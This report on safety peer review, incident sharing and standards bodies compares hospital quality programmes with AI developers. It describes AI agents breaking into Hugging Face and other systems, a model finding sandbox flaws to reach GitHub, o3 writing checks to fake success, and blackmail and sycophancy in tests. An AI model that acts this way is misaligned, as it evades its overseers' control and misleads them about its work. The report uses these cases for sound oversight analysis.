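The American College of Surgeons objected that hospitals usually work on one complication or specialty at a time, whereas the studies combined them (MDedge, *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements*). If urology makes up a tenth of a hospital's operations and the hospital cuts infections among urology patients from 2% to 1%, its overall infection rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a study of all surgery. The objection is fair for small, targeted gains, but a programme that prevented many deaths across its members should have shown a clearer effect in a study of 1.2 million patients.

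The hospitals outside the programme may also have been running their own improvement projects. The two studies therefore show how much membership added to ordinary efforts, not what membership would do at a hospital that made none.

Both research teams concluded that telling hospitals their results may not be enough. Donald Berwick, a former head of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the programme's supporters must link its data more energetically to learning, skill-building and change inside hospitals (MDedge (2015)). His institute had developed a well-known method for doing this, so he was not neutral, but the results are consistent with his view.

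### A randomised trial of peer visits

British lung specialists had reached a similar view several years earlier. Two national audits of care for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing progressively harder, had found wide differences between hospitals. *Introducing the national COPD resources and outcomes project* explains that the organisers doubted that repeating the audit alone would make care consistently good, so they designed a trial of peer review.

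The trial assigned pairs of hospital lung units to an intervention group of 54 units or a control group of 46. All the units received their audit results, but only those in the intervention group also exchanged visits with a partner. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of adding visits to feedback, which the study of New England surgeons could not do.

*Collaborative working within UK NHS secondary care and across sectors for COPD* (Rivas, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) describes the visits. The organisers recommended that each team include a lung doctor, a specialist nurse or physiotherapist, a hospital manager, and someone from the local body that paid for care. One team spent a day reviewing its partner's services and told its partner what it had found, then the two teams wrote an improvement plan together. They swapped roles on another date. Units recorded their progress in diaries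 every month or two and filled in a new audit about a year after the visit.

The trial focused on four services: home oxygen treatment, breathing support through a mask, exercise and education programmes, and early discharge schemes. *A randomised trial of peer review* (Roberts, Stone and colleagues, 2010) found few differences between the groups in the number or quality of these services after a year. According to Rivas and colleagues, none of the differences was statistically significant, although some measures favoured the units that had exchanged visits.

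The trial may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Suppose 60% of control units offered a service at the end, and the visits had raised the figure to 75% in the other group. With 46 units in one group and 54 in the other, the researchers would have had little more than a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result. A year is also a short time to hire staff and set up a service. The trial measured what care hospitals offered, so it cannot show whether any patients lived longer.

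Staff accounts were more positive than the measured results. Interviews and diaries suggested many benefits at most of the units that exchanged visits, but also at some control units. The control units also kept diaries, which may have encouraged them to make changes. One participant told Rivas and colleagues in an interview that the project had led the unit to start talking to the officials who paid for its services, "which hasn't happened up until now".

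Such conversations mattered because the lung teams did not control the money. Visitors could recommend an early-discharge scheme, but the unit still needed someone to fund it. During the trial, the government was moving services from hospitals to community clinics, and many of the local bodies that paid for care were merging. About a third of the clinicians interviewed were working closely with these officials, while others saw them as opponents.

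### The trial's follow-up in 2010

The organisers repeated the exercise in 2010 with 82 units. The Royal College of Physicians' *NHS reorganisation more significant than peer review in improving COPD care* reports that services had improved since 2007 in both groups. More patients had access to early discharge, portable oxygen and end-of-life care. The units that had peer review scored higher for quality, but the difference was not significant.

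One result suggests that the visits influenced what staff worked on. Among units that made major improvements, those in the intervention group were more likely to have made them in the four services the visits covered. Staff also said that an outside team's opinion helped them negotiate with their managers.

The project's leaders called the lack of a measurable benefit disappointing, and argued that constant reorganisation of the National Health Service made a randomised trial less informative. They were partly right, because upheaval makes results more variable, which makes a modest benefit harder to detect, and it may have prevented units from acting on good advice. But random assignment should have spread the upheaval fairly evenly between the groups, so the upheaval is not a good enough reason to dismiss the result. If visits of this kind had a large effect, it should have appeared by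 2010.

### Private accreditation and state inspection

American hospitals must pass an inspection to receive Medicare payments, but can choose who inspects them. About three-quarters pay a private accreditation body, usually the Joint Commission, which inspects without warning every 18 to 36 months and helps hospitals prepare. State agencies inspect the others, normally once a year.

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that used state inspectors. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for the size, location and type of hospital.

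| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. The difference in deaths among medical patients would have been significant at the usual threshold, but not at the stricter one the researchers set because they were making four main comparisons.

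The Joint Commission replied that the study had not properly adjusted for how ill patients were, and that most of the state-inspected hospitals did not perform some of the operations the study covered (PSQH's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*). The hospitals did differ in size, with 93% of the state-inspected ones having fewer than 100 beds, compared with about a third of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues adjusted for patients' other illnesses, but concede that insurance records lack clinical detail. They also expected the comparison to favour accredited hospitals, since richer hospitals are more likely to pay for accreditation.

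Both groups had inspections, so the study could not test whether inspection itself helps. It suggests only that private reviewers, with their extra advice and standards, achieved little more than government inspectors did. The choice of private reviewer also seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals that used one of two accreditors and found a significant difference in only one of 24 outcomes, about as many as chance would produce.

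Other research is more favourable to accreditation. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, cites a count of earlier studies in which only 2% had negative results and 13% had neutral ones. He argues that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. Of the 24 studies of patient outcomes in a 2021 systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, fifteen found benefits, five found no benefit, and none found harm overall. But several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that met more of the standards with hospitals that met fewer, and a well-run hospital would probably do better both at inspections and at keeping patients alive.

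A surprise inspection is a cleaner test, because a hospital cannot choose the week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) followed 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a Joint Commission visit to three weeks after it. Patients admitted during the visit were less likely to die, but the death rate then returned to its previous level, as Lam and colleagues note. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were present. An AI developer's staff might do the same during a peer review, so reviewers have reason to read the records of tests run without visitors.

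### From feedback to changed practice

Surgeons can learn from comparative death rates that they have a problem, but not what is causing it. Watching a colleague do the same operation differently gives them something specific to try, and training helps them introduce the change and check whether it works. The next set of results shows whether deaths have fallen. The New England group combined all these steps and continued them for years, whereas the British visits lasted a day each and units were left to carry out their plans largely by themselves.

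This may plausibly explain the different results, but the studies do not prove it. The New England programme looks more successful partly because its researchers had no control group. McGowan, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?*, describe the evidence on such collaborations as mixed and say it remains unclear what a good one looks like. They studied a programme in Michigan that has improved care in several specialties over a long period, so some collaborations appear to last and work.

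The better-controlled studies suggest that AI developers should not expect much from a shared table of incident rates or a single visit by a rival's engineers. A developer that learned it had twice as many unauthorised network connections as its competitors would still need to find out why, and someone would have to return a few weeks later to check whether the fix had worked.

The British trial also suggests who should attend a peer review. Its visits brought clinicians together with the officials who controlled their budgets, including some they had never met. A review at OpenAI in late May 2026 would have needed both the team that had seen the agents' message board and a leader with the authority to stop the tests.

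## What AI developers already share

AI developers already share some safety information with rivals, but none sends engineers to inspect a competitor the way nuclear operators do. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum can send each other confidential warnings, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. After the attack on Hugging Face, another group of technology companies proposed an exchange for reports of AI incidents.

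### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a non-profit industry body launched in July 2023. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House committee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations in almost three years. That is only part of the Forum's budget, but for comparison, INPO had $99 million to spend in 2010 alone.

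The list does not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. It does include Meta, although Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Evidently, a firm may agree to exchange warnings confidentially while refusing common rules.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

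| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards; tampering with training data |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, attack computers or act autonomously |

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and restricted to members. The agreement deliberately covers only major risks to national security and public safety. It was about a month old when OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it probably wouldn't have covered behavior such as praising bad business plans.

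The agent break-ins fit the agreement better. When an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission in May 2026, the company could have reported it to the other Forum members as a worrying sign of autonomy. But most of the Forum's examples concern outsiders who attack or misuse a model, so an engineer whose own company's agent had escaped might not have thought of the agreement.

### What the Forum has published about its use

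In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum.

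The update gives no figures, and an outsider cannot tell from it how many warnings members sent, whether all six contributed, or whether anyone fixed a fault as a result. The Forum could publish totals without revealing secrets, as NASA does with pilots' reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats what happens after a report as a basic part of a system's design. The Forum's public descriptions mention no duty to act on a warning or deadline for sending one.

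The update also predates the break-ins, so it cannot show whether the channel carried a warning about them. If a warning did reach Anthropic, the company still did not search its records until OpenAI's public disclosure in July.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum seem readier to share information when an outsider threatens them all. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article relaying a Bloomberg report, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a rival's answers without permission. Meserole warns that the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Companies therefore have a safety reason to prevent distillation, as well as a commercial interest in protecting their products from imitators. A developer that reports its own agent's escape gets no such commercial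 benefit, and most of the value goes to its competitors.

### How sharing centres for cyber threats compare

Companies in many industries already warn one another about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A bank that detects an attack can tell its industry's centre, which passes the warning to other banks. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes this kind of sharing as more mature than its AI equivalent and recommends that AI developers draw on its expertise.

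The comparison probably makes candour look easier than it would be for AI developers. A bank that shares an attacker's internet address reveals little about its own mistakes. But it was OpenAI's own agents that broke into Hugging Face, so to write a useful report, the company would have had to explain how it lost control of them.

Any voluntary centre also has to deal with members that read others' warnings but send none. The centre cannot easily tell whether a silent member has had no incidents or is not reporting them. An AI safety body could ask each developer to report every month how many agent runs it had checked and what it had found, even if it had found nothing.

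Meserole told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in the argument, but he is right that trust takes time. He also asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export laws allow companies to share, and on when the government might have to publish information that companies volunteered. He wanted channels to concentrate on warnings that people can act on, so that important ones are not overlooked.

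Many frontier developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Each channel connects one company with the government. A warning that OpenAI gave an official would help Anthropic only if the official passed it on, and the official might first need OpenAI's permission.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate activities. In an accompanying table, the Forum describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after the incident. As under the European rules, a company's rivals need not hear about an accident.

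### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models already on sale, which they accessed through the API that lets customers' software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. They shared their results with each other before publishing them on 27 August.

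*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic had a version of Claude play a user in long invented conversations with four OpenAI models and two of its own. Another copy of Claude scored the replies, usually without information identifying the model that wrote them. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

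OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on their resistance to manipulation, factual accuracy and tendency to deceive. The table gives some of the main results from both companies.

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with dangerous requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Encouraging a user's delusions | Every model did this sometimes, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often |
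| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did this clearly in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in an invented scenario | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Obeying the operator's instructions when a user contradicts them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Answering hard factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors |
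| OpenAI | Cheating or lying under pressure, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but some individual replies were alarming. GPT-4.1 told a simulated user who claimed to be doing a government security assessment how to weaponise anthrax. Anthropic had not tested the external filters that might have stopped such a reply from reaching a real customer.

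### What each company learned about itself

OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. But the exercise extended OpenAI's tests to less familiar situations, such as whether a model would report its own operator's wrongdoing to the press. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results taught it about its models' limitations and gave it new evidence of how well they follow instructions and resist manipulation.

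One weakness OpenAI found in the Claude models, a vulnerability to harmful questions rephrased as history, was easy to exploit. Both Claude models gave a list when asked what the most effective tactics for promoting racism had been in the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted this trick better but had more trouble with requests hidden in code.

Anthropic's long test conversations could also reveal a problem that short tests miss. When a simulated user described what seemed to be delusions, a model would often disagree at first and suggest getting help. After the user ignored this advice for a few turns, the model became more encouraging of the apparent delusions.

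It is hard to show that the exercise prevented any harm. OpenAI had replaced its main models with GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out. Bowman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 was much better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and somewhat less sycophantic, but they do not claim that OpenAI's tests caused these improvements. Both companies were already working on these problems.

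### The limits of the exercise

Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as a precise ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's and had more access to them. Their scenarios were also deliberately extreme, so the rates do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

Some results partly reflected how the tests were built. Anthropic's software described tools to the models in a plain-text format that Anthropic had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because of this format. OpenAI had designed almost all its deception scenarios to expose failures in its own smaller models. Its automatic grader also marked many safe answers as failures, particularly when Claude tactfully redirected a user instead of refusing outright. OpenAI's staff found these grading errors by reading the answers.

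A shared body could avoid some of these problems by employing testers who knew every member's models. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but thought common software would help next time. Anthropic, however, said that such close coordination needs substantial logistical work and would remain a small part of its testing. It said that publishing test materials for everyone to use may work better on a large scale.

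A rival with API access would also have learned very little about the causes of the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic could not have seen OpenAI's test machines, the agents' message board or the alert that staff received on 27 June. It did not even have access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning.

A cross-test could have measured the agents' willingness to cheat. In one of OpenAI's 2025 scenarios, o3 was asked to sort a million numbers faster than was possible. It recognised this, planned to write checks that it could pass anyway, and claimed success. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they were trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had already seen this tendency in its own tests, so it needed better containment more than it needed further evidence of cheating.

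### Proposals to test rivals' models again

OpenAI and Anthropic may test each other's models again, this time under a formal contract. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the possible deal in September 2026. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the data. That promise would help protect trade secrets but could make a disputed result harder to check later.

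According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents.

La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, citing CNBC, reports that Musk used a conference in Los Angeles to propose that rival AI companies run safety tests on one another's new models before release. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. Any company that found something worrying would raise the alarm. Musk conceded that the system might be imperfect but thought it far more likely to find problems than having companies test only their own models. He said his competitors had not agreed to the proposal.

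Rivals have a good reason to look hard for faults in one another's models, while a consultant hoping for repeat business may not. But rivals also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, since a false alarm could delay a competing product. Testing would also show each company what its competitors were about to launch. A joint testing team would reduce these problems if its members could not report to their employers until the developer had released the model.

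A joint team would also save work. If eight companies each released one model and every company tested the other seven, they would have to arrange 56 sets of tests, while a joint team could test each model once and arrange only eight.

Testing before release could catch a fault like sycophancy, which shows up in conversation, but it would come too late to prevent accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the Hugging Face attack.

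### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Alliance was a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

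The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange where members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example. The exchange would look for failures that recur across companies, then publish advice and, where appropriate, ready-made tests and rules for detecting attacks. It would examine monitoring, human decisions and suppliers as well as the model, which suits the 2026 break-ins better than testing the model alone. The draft also calls for independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

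Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the incidents that members would have to report:

- An AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the passwords or permissions it had. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

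These triggers are much more specific than the Forum's "capabilities of concern", and they cover attacks by the developer's own agent. The Medicare break-in would clearly have met them. The table applies SAFE's deadlines to the break-in, counting from 12 August, by which time OpenAI knew about it. The deadlines come from Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*.

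| Duty | Deadline | Date in the Medicare case | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | Soon after 12 August | Emailed the agency on 10 September |
| Tell customers if their data may be exposed | 72 hours | 15 August | Found no evidence that the agent saw personal information |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 18 August | The exchange did not exist |
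| Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate | 30 days | 11 September | The case became public in late September |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November | |

SAFE would therefore have known about the break-in more than three weeks before the Australian agency did. That would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened a month before 12 August. To prevent that attack, somebody at OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access of 26 May as a near miss. A report within four business days would have arrived by 1 June, nearly three weeks before the Medicare break-in and almost six before the attack on Hugging Face. The exchange would still have needed time to analyse the report and warn other members, and OpenAI would have had to act on its own discovery.

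### Reporting without legal protection

SAFE has no agreement with a regulator like the one that protects pilots who report to NASA. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that a victim's lawyers could demand the records that members must preserve. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to report as little as possible.

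The drafters had reason to keep those rights. A company whose servers an agent has damaged should be able to claim compensation, and a private group also cannot cancel that right. A near miss, however, often leaves no victim with a claim. Australia's review suggested exploring a law that would protect only near-miss reports. Such a law would take little away from anyone and would cover the warnings most useful before an accident.

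SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that Nvidia was handing the Alliance to the foundation to give it a neutral home, and lists SAFE among the Alliance's expected results. None of the five companies that led the drafting belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Unless the frontier developers join, SAFE will receive reports of their agents' break-ins mainly from the victims, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

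## Plans for a frontier AI standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own to set safety standards for the most capable models and possibly test them. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time, proposed the idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. This was the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and a week before the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

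Hassabis was responding to a different problem. In June the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He wanted Washington to replace improvised orders with a regular system of tests, which helps explain why his plan focuses on releases.

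### What Hassabis proposed

The body would examine only "frontier-class" models, meaning those that score above certain thresholds on tests the body chooses. It would raise the thresholds as models improved. The rules could apply to models from any country, including open models that anyone can download. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was involved. It could also test whether agents try to get past their safeguards or show signs of deception, and check that a model's written reasoning stays readable to people.

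The developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it any safer. The body might revise its tests every three months and drop any that have become too easy.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, or by when. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants a precise timetable for making it compulsory.

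The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent, and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the dangers became serious enough. Each developer would lose less by pausing jointly than by pausing alone. Hassabis mentions this power only briefly, and does not say who would order a slowdown or what would happen to a developer that refused. Developers outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. In the week after the essay appeared, Kahn reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained a model almost as good as the best American ones.

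### What a pre-release review would miss

A review just before release would come too late to prevent accidents in a developer's own tests. If OpenAI had planned to release the model involved in the Hugging Face attack in early September, a 30-day review would have started in August, weeks after the attack.

Other incidents also happened inside AI developers. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post the result of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a public website for sharing code, but the model was in a sandbox without access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding flaws in the sandbox, then used them to reach GitHub. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually.

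Testing each released model could still reveal a tendency that its successor might share, such as cheating on impossible tasks. But OpenAI already knew about that tendency, so a warning would have helped only if somebody had made the company act on it.

The review would probably also have missed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Hassabis's list of tests does not include sycophancy, and he does not say whether a small update to a released model would need a review. If such updates did, the five major updates that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in about a year could have spent up to 150 days in total under review.

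The body's own tests would also carry some risk, because its examiners would have to turn off some of the models' safeguards, as developers do in their own tests. If the body tested every developer's models, it would be a shared supplier, like the contractor Irregular, and one open internet connection in its test environment could expose the public to several companies' newest models. The body would therefore need stricter containment than the developers had in 2026.

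### How well FINRA polices brokers

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and the firms they work for. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation: the industry funds it, and it sets and enforces rules for its members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

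The evidence on how well FINRA uses this power is mostly critical. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than meet their obligations. If proper compliance costs a firm $10 million a year, and neglecting it brings a $5 million fine every other year, the firm saves an average of $7.5 million a year by breaking the rules. An AI developer might make the same calculation if a month's delay cost it more than any penalty the standards body could impose.

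FINRA has also been slow to use a newer power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although public records suggested that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may gain from drawing attention to bad brokers. Its finding and Bennett's complaint both suggest that FINRA is lenient, but neither shows how much more investors would lose without it.

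Another difference is that FINRA's examiners look at how a firm conducts its daily business, while the experts at Hassabis's proposed body would mainly test a product just before launch. A body modeled more closely on FINRA would therefore inspect developers' test environments and monitoring, where the break-ins of 2026 began.

### From a White House draft to a private plan

Rivals praised the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design. The SEC would supervise that body, and Kahn explains that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers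 to a self-regulatory organisation.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, that the process stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

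Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a safety standards body by early September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

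Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its planned tasks:

- Support outside organisations that test models before release.
- Write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents.
- Define how developers' voluntary safety promises should work in practice.
- Set qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners disagree about whether the Standards Authority should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, but some planners doubt it has the resources. It has also had trouble keeping a leader. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months.

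The planners have considered well-known people from both political parties for the top posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as chair. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. His expertise would be valuable, but he would be advising a body that sets standards for OpenAI. The planners had reportedly not formally approached everyone on their list.

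Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among the first to have their models assessed, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that the companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. As planned, the Standards Authority would therefore lack both compulsory membership and a government supervisor, which give FINRA much of its power. INPO, the nuclear industry's review body, also relied on a regulator in its hardest case.

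The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by 4 December 2026. On that day, executives from all three attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented principles for AI. One principle is that developers and the organisations that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

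If the Standards Authority launches, its reporting guidelines could do more than its pre-release tests to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The guidelines could cover internal tests and near misses, and require a developer to warn other members as well as the Standards Authority. But an unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, and that this may not solve the problem.

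### Who examines, who pays and who can block

The main alternatives differ in how much they would reveal about a developer's internal work. In the table, "presumably" marks an inference from the design.

| Design | Who examines | Who pays | Who can block a release | Would it cover internal use and tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Its own experts, with federal agencies | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market | Mostly not, since review starts shortly before release |
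| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps its own staff | Presumably its members | No announced power | Possibly, through incident reports and audits |
| Amodei's federal regulator | A government agency | Presumably the government | The agency, from its first day | Only if it could also inspect developers |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with lasting access | Depends on the arrangement | Only the developer | Yes |
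| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | Presumably the developer | Only the developer | Yes |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it as a federal agency that could block a model's release immediately. The Standards Authority might have to persuade a company to obey, but this agency would not. Legal power helps only if the agency understands the danger and is willing to act. The Federal Aviation Administration had the power to ground aircraft, but it did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX until after the second crash.

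Australia's planned law would apply to more of a developer's work. According to Piper Alderman, companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. That requirement could cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, though the government has not yet drafted the law or set a start date.

### Embedded evaluators

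Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators, who would verify a company's safety measures from inside the company. In September he committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not its rivals did. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the day Amodei's essay appeared. ETV Bharat reproduces their posts.

Such an evaluator might have noticed the agents' message board at OpenAI in late May 2026, or the alert of 27 June. Unlike the investigators who came after the Hugging Face attack, a permanent evaluator could have followed the problem as it developed.

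Access alone would not have stopped the tests, since OpenAI's own staff had seen the message board. An evaluator would need a direct way to reach someone who could stop a run, and a deadline for that person to reply. Evaluators would also need permission to warn other developers, or each company would learn only from its own mistakes. An evaluator who spends years with the same engineers may come to share their assumptions. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but it would make developers worry more about their secrets.

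### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models with internal controls, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports.

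Unlike Hassabis's review, these controls apply during training as well as deployment. They also specifically address the possibility of a model hacking into other systems. The accord would therefore cover the kind of tests that went wrong in 2026, if the companies carry it out properly.

The agreement is voluntary and sets no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that in June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release, so the accord was a move back towards what he called "self-policing".

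CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced deadlines after meeting with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

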